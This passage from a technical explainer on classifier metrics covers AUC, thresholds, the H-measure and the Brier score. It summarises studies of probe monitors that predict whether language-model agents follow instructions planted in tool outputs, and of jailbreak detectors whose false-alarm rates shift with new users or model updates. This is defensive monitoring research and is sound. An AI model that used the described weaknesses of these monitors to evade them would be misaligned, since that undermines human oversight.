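The FPR per check doesn't determine the FPR per task, because checks on the same task are rarely independent. With a 5% FPR per check, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks stays at 5% if they all react to the same feature of the task, and reaches 50% if no two of them ever raise a false alarm together. Gao recommends first deciding which unit an alarm interrupts, then setting the threshold on the highest score from each unit. Suppose the negative cases at 0.7 and 0.3 were two checks of one harmless task, and those at 0.2 and 0.1 were two checks of another. A threshold of 0.5 would raise a false alarm on one check in four but on one task in two. Certifying a 5% limit per task then takes 59 harmless tasks, however many checks each one contains.

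For ten independent checks to add up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, each check would need an FPR of about 0.5%.

### Monitors for language-model agents

Gao applied these rules to monitors that read a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, scores each case. The four tasks were to predict whether a user's input is high-stakes, whether a model will refuse a request, whether an agent will follow an instruction planted in a tool's output, and whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task. For each task, Gao compared a monitor that uses activations, one that uses only the visible text, and a combination of the two. Gao set the thresholds on separate negative cases to certify, with 95% confidence, that the FPR stays within limits of 5% and 10%.

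| Task | Monitor | AUC | FPR / TPR at the 5% limit | FPR / TPR at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | text | 0.940 | 0.003 / 0.378 | 0.050 / 0.666 |
| High-stakes input | combined | 0.957 | 0.007 / 0.642 | 0.023 / 0.742 |
| Refusal | text | 0.899 | 0.047 / 0.613 | 0.118 / 0.741 |
| Refusal | combined | 0.935 | 0.024 / 0.719 | 0.091 / 0.782 |
| Planted instruction | text | 0.786 | 0.027 / 0.053 | 0.200 / 0.579 |
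| Planted instruction | activations (last token) | 0.803 | 0 / 0.053 | 0.187 / 0.526 |
| Planted instruction | combined | 0.799 | 0 / 0.026 | 0.200 / 0.579 |
| Browser task failure | activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

On high-stakes inputs, the TPR was only 0.642 at the 5% FPR limit, despite an AUC of 0.957. This was partly because the threshold was strict. Gao had only 69 negatives for calibration, so the threshold was the highest of their scores, and the FPR on test data was only 0.7%. More negatives would have allowed a lower threshold and probably a higher TPR. They might not have helped much with refusals, which already had 372 negatives. Without the 95% guarantee, the activation monitor's TPR on refusals would have risen only from 0.719 to 0.748 at the 5% limit. Gao had decided beforehand that a usable monitor should reach a TPR of 0.8 at both limits, and none did.

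The AUC also understated how much activations helped. For high-stakes inputs, adding activations to the text monitor raised the AUC by less than 0.02 but raised the TPR at the 5% limit by 0.26.

The planted-instruction results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, attempted each test case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt, and as a detection if it flagged any attempt that carried out the planted instruction. Of the 82 cases that reached the monitoring point, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, so 31 counted in both groups.

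A secondary monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUC of 0.922 on single attempts, far above the others. Yet it caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit and four at the 10% limit. These results are not strictly comparable, because the AUC compares single attempts, while detections are counted per case using its highest-scoring attempt. A monitor can separate most attempts well and still give a few safe ones very high scores. With ten attempts per case, those few determine the threshold.

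The 10% FPR limits did not hold on the test data. The threshold for the monitor that reads the last token's activations was the fifth-highest score among 100 calibration cases, which should have kept the FPR below 8.9% with 95% confidence. But 14 of the 75 negative test cases triggered it, an FPR of 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The text and combined monitors both reached an FPR of 20.0%. The calibration and test sets used different user tasks, which apparently shifted the scores. At the 5% limit, all the correct detections came from one of the four groups of tasks, which involved the workplace chat program Slack. The text monitor's FPR was 14.3% in that group and 2.7% overall.

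The browser tasks had only 23 independent negatives for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold and raised no alarms. Reporting the resulting FPR of zero as a success would have been misleading.

Gao also trained the refusal monitor to rank well at FPRs below 10% instead of over the whole range. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its TPR at the 10% limit rose from 0.778 to 0.811 and its FPR fell. This is only weak evidence that choosing by AUC can pick the wrong monitor, because Gao had already seen the test results and the same approach aimed at a 5% limit lowered the TPR.

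Some of the evidence is weak. Gao had required at least 40 positive cases in the AgentDojo test but got 38, and so labels that test as having insufficient support. Catching none of 38 cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The AgentDojo and browser tests each used a single layer of one small model, and AgentDojo covered only one kind of attack. The refusal test shared 207 of its 969 requests with the training data, although the combined monitor did about as well on the other 762, with an AUC of 0.943 and a TPR of 0.707 at the 5% limit. The results also depend on how often an agent retries a task. When Gao counted only one of the ten attempts per case, the text monitor's TPR at the 10% limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.94, depending on which attempt was counted. Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors generally fail, and the first two tasks give a good reason to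 use them.

### One probe, four writing styles

The AgentDojo thresholds failed on different tasks of the same kind. Scores can also shift when only the wording changes. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested this with probes that read the activations of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and judge whether a medical answer is correct. They had a language model rewrite 500 exam questions, each paired with a correct and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand notes and casual internet writing. They trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on all four versions of the other 100.

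For Llama-3-8B, the average AUC was 0.775 on textbook prose and 0.095 lower on the other styles. The best threshold, meaning the one with the largest difference between TPR and FPR, changed much more than the AUC did.

| Style | AUC | Best threshold | Accuracy at the best threshold | Accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 0.64 | 0.765 | 0.740 |
| Patient | 0.730 | 0.97 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
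| Clinical note | 0.681 | 1.00 | 0.650 | 0.595 |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.04 | 0.680 | 0.630 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that a change of style preserves the ranking but not the score scale. The best thresholds vary widely between styles, but using 0.5 everywhere instead lowered this probe's accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, and the largest drop for any of the four models was 9 points. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so a threshold can move a long way without changing many classifications. The best thresholds were also chosen on the same 200 test items used to measure their accuracy, which makes the thresholds noisy and their measured accuracy too high. The study does not report how accurate the textbook threshold of 0.64 would have been on the other styles.

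The ranking did not stay accurate after every change. On questions from a different medical exam collection, the average AUC dropped by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60, and choosing a new threshold can't fix that.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text have the same problem, and a false positive can mean accusing a student of cheating. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a standard text classifier on nine of the ten topics in a large benchmark and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each topic. The average AUC was 0.934, not far below the 0.982 that the same kind of classifier reached when trained on every topic, but the TPR at an FPR of 1% fell from 0.801 to 0.588. Even the 0.588 assumes a threshold chosen separately for each topic, using its test texts.

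Despite the high AUC, 60.4% of the 5,000 human texts scored 0.95 or higher, meaning that the classifier was nearly certain a machine had written them. A teacher who picked 0.95 as a cautious threshold would have flagged most of them. The AUC stayed high because the machine-written texts usually scored even closer to 1. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a similar detector that separated the two classes well on a new domain, but its default threshold of 0.5 was badly off because the scores had shifted as a group. The paper suggests fixing the threshold on validation data from the original domain, since nobody can tune it on cases that have not arrived yet.

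This is realistic, but it doesn't guarantee the intended FPR. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for eight detectors on 2,000 human-written and 2,000 machine-written texts from one benchmark, GEN, aiming for an FPR of 5%. On other texts from GEN, the FPRs ranged from 3.5% to 5.4%. On a second benchmark, HART, they ranged from 2.8% to 9.9%, and on a third, DetectRL-X, from 3.9% to 30.2%. The table shows four of the detectors. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are established tools, log-likelihood is a simple baseline that measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and CPD is the paper's new method.

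| Detector | AUC on GEN | FPR on GEN | AUC on DetectRL-X | FPR on DetectRL-X | TPR on DetectRL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.464 | 3.8% | 0.684 | 30.2% | 57.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.470 | 3.9% | 0.694 | 24.9% | 49.2% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.430 | 5.4% | 0.555 | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| CPD | 0.942 | 3.8% | 0.919 | 7.0% | 70.4% |

Binoculars had a higher AUC on DetectRL-X than on GEN, but its FPR was also eight times as high. A higher AUC on new data therefore doesn't mean that the threshold still works. A steady FPR isn't enough either, since log-likelihood stayed within the FPR limit but detected almost nothing. CPD held up best, though its FPR of 7.0% was still 40% higher than intended.

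### New users and updated models

A threshold set on tidy cases can fail on the ones users bring. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors of jailbreak prompts, which try to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector's FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four chat models it was used with. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could explain an FPR of up to about 9%, which is below that range.

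Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead brought the FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but much of the earlier detection had depended on the higher FPR. On one chat model, the average TPR over twelve families of jailbreak prompts fell from 0.965 to 0.570. For one of these families, the AUC was 0.942, but the TPR was only 0.114 at an FPR of 5.4% and reached 1 at an FPR of 7.6%. When so many positive cases have almost the same score, a tiny error in the threshold can change whether the detector catches all of them or hardly any.

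Scores can shift even when the cases stay the same, because someone updates the underlying model. Adding 0.25 to all eight scores in the running example would leave the AUC at 0.875 but raise the FPR at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.25 to 0.5. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of such updates on probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold for a 1% FPR, then replaced the language model with a later version and kept the probe and threshold the same. The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

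| | FPR limit | FPR after the update | TPR before → after | AUC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in FPR | 1% | 15.1% | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Largest fall in FPR | 1% | about 0.05% | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

Most of the large changes came from updates that turned a raw language model into one that follows instructions. Updates between versions that already followed instructions usually did less damage. However, Shire and Kim also changed the data and the prompt format between the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

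Resetting the threshold after a model update needs no new labels. The operator keeps the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, scores them again with the updated model and sets a new threshold from those scores. This brought the FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in all nine comparisons for which Shire and Kim report it. The stored prompts can also be used to detect when an update has shifted the FPR. A check based on the mean and spread of their scores before and after an update caught 92% of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved, and gave a false alarm in 10% of the others. A check based on changes in AUC caught 2%. Stored prompts can't be used to detect a change in what users send, so a team also needs a fresh sample of negatives from current use.

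If nobody has labelled any current cases, the share of all cases that the classifier flags gives a rough idea:

share flagged = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

Suppose at most 1% of cases are positive and the classifier starts flagging 15% of all cases. It must then be flagging at least 14% of the negatives, whatever its TPR. The flagged share is much less informative about misses. At a prevalence of 1%, it would fall by at most one percentage point if the classifier stopped catching positives altogether.

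## Comparing classifiers before the threshold is known

People often have to choose a classifier before they know what its errors will cost. A hospital group may buy one screening test for clinics that offer different treatments, and a bank may keep the same credit model while the economy changes. A classifier whose ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere is the better choice whatever the costs. But the curves of similar classifiers usually cross, and then the choice depends on how much weight each possible cost gets. Many researchers then use AUC as an overall average. In 2009 the statistician David Hand argued that this average is unfair, and the dispute has continued since.

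### Hand's argument against AUC

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, starts from the costs of errors. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, the best threshold for calibrated scores is c = F/(F + M), as in the previous section. Only the ratio of the costs matters for the threshold, so we can scale them to add up to 1. A false alarm then costs c, a miss costs 1 − c, and the average loss per case is

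loss = c × (1 − π) × FPR + (1 − c) × π × (1 − TPR)

where π is the prevalence. The argument then runs as follows.

1. For each c, use the threshold with the lowest loss. If the scores are calibrated, this threshold is c. We can assume that they are, because a strictly increasing recalibration leaves AUC unchanged.
2. Since c is unknown, average the lowest loss over a distribution of values of c.
3. Suppose this distribution is the same as the distribution of the classifier's own scores. Write f for the density of all scores, f₁ for that of the positive cases and f₀ for that of the negative cases. Among cases with a score of c, a share c is positive, so c × f(c) = π × f₁(c) and (1 − c) × f(c) = (1 − π) × f₀(c).
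4. Putting this into the average gives π(1 − π) × [∫ FPR(c) f₁(c) dc + ∫ (1 − TPR(c)) f₀(c) dc].
5. Each integral is the probability that a random negative case outscores a random positive one, which is 1 − AUC.

The result is

average loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC)

A higher AUC means a lower average loss only if the average weights costs according to the classifier's own scores. Two classifiers with different score distributions are then judged with different cost weightings. Hand calls this incoherent, because the relative harm of a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation doesn't depend on which classifier a hospital uses. He compares it to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres and calling the one with the larger number taller.

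The running example and the rival ordering of its eight cases, from the section on other rank metrics, both have an AUC of 0.875, for instance. Isotonic regression turns the running example's scores into two probabilities of 1, three of 2/3 and three of 0, and the rival's into three of 1, three of 1/3 and two of 0. At c = 0 or c = 1, one kind of error carries no penalty, so the best threshold gives no loss. The running example is therefore judged only at c = 2/3, where a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, and the rival only at c = 1/3, where a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm.

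| | Loss of running example | Loss of rival |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1/3 (a miss is twice as bad) | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| c = 2/3 (a false alarm is twice as bad) | 0.083 | 0.042 |

Each classifier is judged at the costs where the other does better. Each has a loss of 0.083 there, with a weight of 3/8, so both averages are 0.031. The formula gives the same number with an AUC of 0.9375, the area under the convex hull, because the best thresholds never fall where the curve dips below the hull. At any single value of c in this table, one classifier has half the loss of the other, but their AUCs are equal.

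### The H-measure

Hand's alternative uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier. It also compares the average loss L with the loss L_max of a classifier whose scores are unrelated to the labels, for which the best policy at each c is to flag everyone or no one:

H = 1 − L/L_max

H is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one that cannot tell the classes apart. An H of 0.6 means that the classifier's loss is 60% lower than it would be with the latter ranking.

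Hand considered making all values of c equally likely, but this gives extreme cost ratios as much weight as moderate ones. He chose the density 6c(1 − c), a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, which peaks at equal costs and falls to zero at both ends. He admits that this choice is partly arbitrary and recommends that researchers who know more about the costs use their own distribution and also report results under the default. For someone who thinks misses are probably worse than false alarms, he suggests a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 4, which peaks at c = 1/4. Swapping the parameters suits someone who thinks false alarms are probably worse.

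| | Running example | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| H with the default costs | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| H if misses are probably worse | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| H if false alarms are probably worse | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| H with the default costs, negatives × 10 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The default doesn't distinguish the two classifiers on the eight cases, because their curves are mirror images and the default treats both kinds of error alike. The last row shows that H, unlike AUC, depends on prevalence. Hand considers this necessary because the loss from misclassification depends on how many cases of each class there are.

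The default has since changed. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, recommend a beta distribution with parameters 1 + π and 2 − π, which peaks at c = π. They argue that people usually care more about errors on the rarer class, such as fraudulent transactions. If 1% of cases are positive, the distribution peaks where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But the distribution is wide, and its average c is 0.34, where a miss is only about twice as bad. H values computed with different defaults are not comparable.

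### Thresholds from the scores of random cases

Hand's derivation assumes that people always use the best threshold for their costs. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, consider this too optimistic. Users may not know the ROC curve, and the best threshold on validation data may not be best on new data. They show that AUC has a coherent meaning without this assumption.

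In their version, the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case, and c is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, whatever the threshold. They scale the two costs to add up to 2 instead of 1, so that with equal costs each error costs 1 and the loss is the error rate. The expected loss is then

2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + (π² + (1 − π)²)/2

For the eight cases this is 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125, which equals 1 minus the average accuracy of 0.6875 from Hand and Till's formula. The two agree because a cost that varies independently of the threshold averages out to equal costs. The distribution of c is now the same for every classifier, so Hand's objection no longer applies.

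Because a random threshold is often far from the best one, the expected loss is high even for good classifiers. When half of the cases are positive, it is 0.25 for a perfect ranking and 0.75 for a completely reversed one.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept the result but doubt that it describes what anyone would do. If the threshold doesn't depend on the cost, only the average cost matters, and a user could pick the best threshold for that average. In the running example, that threshold is 0.4, which gives an error rate of 0.125 instead of 0.3125. A random threshold would make sense only for someone with no labelled cases and no idea of the costs.

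Flach and colleagues also point out that the H-measure is a rescaled version of the area under the cost curve, which Drummond and Holte had introduced earlier. A cost curve plots the lowest loss against a single number that combines cost and prevalence. Flach and colleagues prefer the area under this curve because it doesn't depend on prevalence and weights all conditions equally, and they consider equal weighting no more arbitrary than Hand's beta distribution.

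### When a set share of cases is selected

Hand's objection does not depend on costs. *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2013) makes the same argument with accuracy. AUC is a linear function of a classifier's average accuracy when thresholds are drawn from the distribution of its own calibrated scores. Using AUC therefore amounts to believing that a threshold of 0.9 is likely if the hospital chooses logistic regression and unlikely if it chooses a random forest.

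They make an exception for screening, where a team selects a set share of cases, such as the 2% of transactions it has time to investigate. Whether it selects a case with a probability of 0.91 then depends on how many others score higher. The threshold should differ between classifiers, because it has to produce the same workload. If the share is not yet known, averaging over possible shares treats all classifiers alike, and AUC is coherent. With every share equally likely,

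average TPR = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC

AUC's weakness is that it treats every share of cases a team might select as equally likely. The rival catches one more positive case than the running example when the team selects three cases and one fewer when it selects five, and they tie at every other workload. AUC weights both workloads equally, so the two classifiers have the same AUC, but a team that can never handle more than three cases would do better with the rival. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) give the example of Stoneman syndrome, which affects about one person in two million. No one would flag 90% of the population for further tests, but AUC gives this policy as much weight as flagging a tiny share.

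A team that knows roughly what share of cases it will flag can compare classifiers better by averaging the TPR over only the likely shares than by using AUC. If it knows the exact share, it can simply compare the TPRs at that share.

### Matching the metric to the way people set thresholds

Hand and his critics had each assumed one way of choosing thresholds. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, consider several ways and find the metric that corresponds to each. They assume that all values of c are equally likely and again scale the costs to add up to 2. The last column shows their results applied to the eight cases.

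| How the threshold is set | Expected loss | Eight cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5, whatever the costs | error rate, or 1 − accuracy | 0.25 |
| At random between 0 and 1 | average absolute error | 0.325 |
| Equal to c (score-driven) | Brier score | 0.150 |
| To flag a random share of cases | π(1 − π)(1 − 2 × AUC) + 1/2 | 0.3125 |
| To flag a share of 1 − c (rate-driven) | π(1 − π)(1 − 2 × AUC) + 1/3 | 0.146 |
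| The best threshold for each c | Brier score after isotonic regression | 0.083 |

The fourth row is a shorter form of Flach and colleagues' result. The rate-driven method uses the costs to set the share of cases flagged. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.2 and the user flags the top 80%. This method uses only the ranking, so dividing the eight scores by ten leaves its expected loss at 0.146, while the score-driven method's loss rises from 0.150 to 0.436.

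The paper's example compares two models on the same data. Model A is naive Bayes, which often ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities, and model B is a decision tree.

| Model | AUC | Brier score | Expected loss, threshold fixed at 0.5 | Expected loss, score-driven | Expected loss, rate-driven | Expected loss, best threshold for each c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.510 | 0.328 | 0.188 | 0.095 |
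| B | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.375 | 0.231 | 0.248 | 0.209 |

(Model B's score-driven loss should equal its Brier score, so one of the two published figures, 0.24 and 0.231, is slightly off.) AUC favours A, which is better with rate-driven thresholds, while the Brier score favours B, which is better with score-driven thresholds. Someone who trusts the scores as probabilities should therefore choose B, and someone who uses only the ranking should choose A. A with rate-driven thresholds also beats B with any of the first three methods, but this can't be worked out from an AUC of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.24 alone, because they are on different scales.

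The last column is a lower limit on the loss that users will rarely reach, because it uses the best threshold for every cost and chooses that threshold on the same data used to measure the loss. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore recommend this measure only when a reliable ROC curve is available for choosing thresholds. They recommend the Brier score when the scores are good probabilities, possibly after recalibration, and AUC when neither condition holds.

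Rate-driven thresholds work poorly when positives are rare, because the share of cases flagged depends on the costs and not on how many positives there are. At a prevalence of 1%, the formula gives an expected loss of at least 0.32 even for a perfect ranking, while flagging no one gives a loss of 0.01. The link between AUC and these thresholds is therefore a poor reason to prefer AUC for rare events.

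### Log loss and the Brier score as averages over costs

The link between the Brier score and the costs of decisions can be checked one case at a time. Go back to costs that add up to 1, and use c as the threshold. A positive case with a score of s is missed whenever c is above s, and the miss costs 1 − c. Adding this up over all such values of c gives

∫ from s to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − s)²/2

A negative case with score s causes a false alarm whenever c is at or below s, at a cost of c, which integrates to s²/2 over all values of c. Each case's loss is half its contribution to the Brier score, so the average loss over all costs is half the Brier score, or 0.075 for the running example. Scaling the two error costs to add up to 2 removes the factor of one half.

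In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state the relationship without the factor of 2, although they derive it in their proof. The factor doesn't affect which classifier has the lower loss, but it matters when comparing a Brier score with a loss calculated another way.

Log loss weights each value of c by 1/(c(1 − c)). For a positive case, this gives

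∫ from s to 1 of (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ from s to 1 of 1/c dc = −ln(s)

which is the usual penalty, and a negative case gives −ln(1 − s) in the same way. The weight is 4 at c = 0.5 and 101 at c = 0.01, so log loss puts much more emphasis on situations where one error is far worse than the other. This explains why a confident mistake is so expensive. A positive case with a score of 0.001 is missed even when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and these are the situations that log loss weights most. Accuracy is the opposite extreme, with all its weight at c = 0.5.

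### Averaging over a plausible range of costs

These standard weights are unlikely to match a particular problem. Experts can rarely state an exact cost ratio, but they can often give limits. Flores and colleagues quote several views on how much worse it is to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim implies 10 to 1, Benjamin Franklin proposed 100 to 1, and the median answer in a survey of US law students about burglary cases was 5 to 1. A false alarm here is a wrongful punishment, so these ratios correspond to values of c between 0.83 and 0.99. The Brier score gives this range only 16% of its weight, and Hand's original H-measure gives it 7%.

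Flores and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the loss only over the plausible range, from a to b. This average can be calculated from two Brier scores. The first uses the classifier's scores, with any below a raised to a and any above b lowered to b. The second uses the labels themselves as forecasts, with 0 replaced by a and 1 replaced by b.

average loss from a to b = (first Brier score − second Brier score) / (2(b − a))

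Suppose a miss is between four and nine times as bad as a false alarm, so c lies between 0.1 and 0.2. The running example then has an average loss of 0.056, compared with 0.075 for flagging everyone. If we divide its scores by ten, they all fall below 0.1, so the classifier flags no one and its loss rises to 0.425. The measure therefore penalizes bad probabilities, as the Brier score does, but only if they change decisions within the range.

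The paper also gives a version for log loss, but the published formula has the wrong sign, so every loss would be zero or negative.

Limiting the range answers an objection from medical statisticians. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers had argued that the Brier score doesn't show whether a test is clinically useful, and that net benefit does. Net benefit is closely related to the loss:

net benefit = π − loss/(1 − c)

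Flores and colleagues repeated their simulation, in which 20% of patients have the disease. Three of the simulated tests show the problem. Lower is better for both Brier scores, and higher is better for net benefit.

| Simulated test | AUC | Brier score, all costs | Brier score, c from 5% to 20% | Net benefit at c = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Well calibrated | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
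| High specificity | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The ordinary Brier score ranks the highly sensitive test last by a wide margin, because it includes situations where false alarms are very harmful. At the thresholds that matter for this disease, the same test is the best of the three. The limited Brier score ranks the eight tests and simple rules in the simulation in nearly the same order as net benefit at 5%. The exception is the rule of treating everyone, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%. AUC barely separates the three tests.

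The result depends on the limits, so researchers should set them before seeing the results. Otherwise they could pick a range that favors their own classifier.

### What researchers report

To see which metrics researchers use, Flores and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML, FAccT and CHIL conferences and list the metrics in those with binary classifiers. CHIL covers machine learning in health care.

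| Share of binary-classifier papers that report | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| AUC | second to accuracy | second to accuracy | 78.8% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

Fewer than 15% of the papers reported proper scoring rules such as the Brier score and log loss. The main findings held with a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers checked only a few papers by hand. They found the counts for accuracy and AUC reliable, but those for precision and recall less so.

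Flores and colleagues classify accuracy and net benefit as suited to decisions about one case at a time with a known threshold, and the Brier score and log loss as suited to the same decisions when the threshold is uncertain. Precision and recall among the top k suit selecting a known number of cases, and AUC suits selection when that number is uncertain. The second model's reading suggested that most of the papers were about separate decisions on each case, which would make AUC a poor match. They left this out of their main results because it required more complicated judgements from the model.

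Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, cite an earlier survey in which about 97% of published results on classifier performance were error rates. They warn that researchers often choose a metric because others in their field use it. They also note that ranking classifiers by AUC or the H-measure may not match their ranking at the threshold eventually used. Both measures average over thresholds and are meant for choosing a classifier before the threshold is known.

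### Prevalence and the use of AUC for risk tools

Li (2024) defends AUC in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, arguing that a metric should not change just because positives are more or less common in a data set. Li compared 18 metrics on five kinds of model and a random guesser in 156 simulated scenarios, which varied the prevalence of positives but kept the sample size and the relationships between variables the same. AUC varied least, both in its value for a given model and in how it ranked the models. Li attributes this to AUC's use of all thresholds instead of one.

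AUC does not depend on prevalence, which is a good reason to use it for comparing how well a model ranks cases in different populations. It is a weaker reason for using AUC to choose a model for one population, because the better choice can depend on prevalence. On the eight cases, the running example and its rival both make one error at their best thresholds. With ten copies of each negative case, the running example makes at least two errors and the rival still makes one. Both classifiers have the same AUC in both situations, so AUC does not show that the rival has become the better choice.

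Li's opening example is predicting reoffending, where the use of AUC is particularly controversial. The data cover 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, of whom 2,775 reoffended. Li trained five models on characteristics such as age and earlier offences, and calculated every metric except AUC at a threshold of 0.5. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, had the highest AUC and accuracy but also wrongly flagged the most people. A random forest and linear discriminant analysis wrongly flagged the fewest. A higher threshold would reduce gradient boosting's false alarms, but the AUC doesn't show whether it would then still catch more reoffenders than the others.

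Hand's argument raises a further problem for such tools. A calibrated model's average score equals the prevalence, so the average c that AUC implies does too. In Broward County this is 0.45, which treats wrongly flagging someone as slightly less harmful than missing a reoffender. The legal maxims imply a c of 0.83 or higher, although they concern punishment, and a risk score may lead to milder measures such as closer supervision. Flores and colleagues object that a model trained to predict outcomes should not also determine how bad each error is. For a disease that affects 1% of people, the average c would be 0.01, but a miss is not necessarily 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

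Equal AUCs can also hide unequal treatment. A tool may rank people equally well within two groups but overstate the risk in one of them, so a common threshold would wrongly flag more people in that group. Flores and colleagues warn that comparing groups by ranking metrics can mislead in this way when calibration is poor. They also cite *The misuse of AUC*, a 2023 paper on high-impact risk assessment, for the point that AUC doesn't reflect error rates at the thresholds in use.

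AUC is best suited to comparing risk tools when each jurisdiction can detain or supervise only a fixed number of people, and that number varies from place to place. Even then, AUC gives weight to numbers that no jurisdiction would choose. If the decision about one person doesn't limit the decisions about others, a court can instead agree on a range of weights for false positives relative to false negatives, then compare the tools' average loss over that range and their false positive rates in each group.
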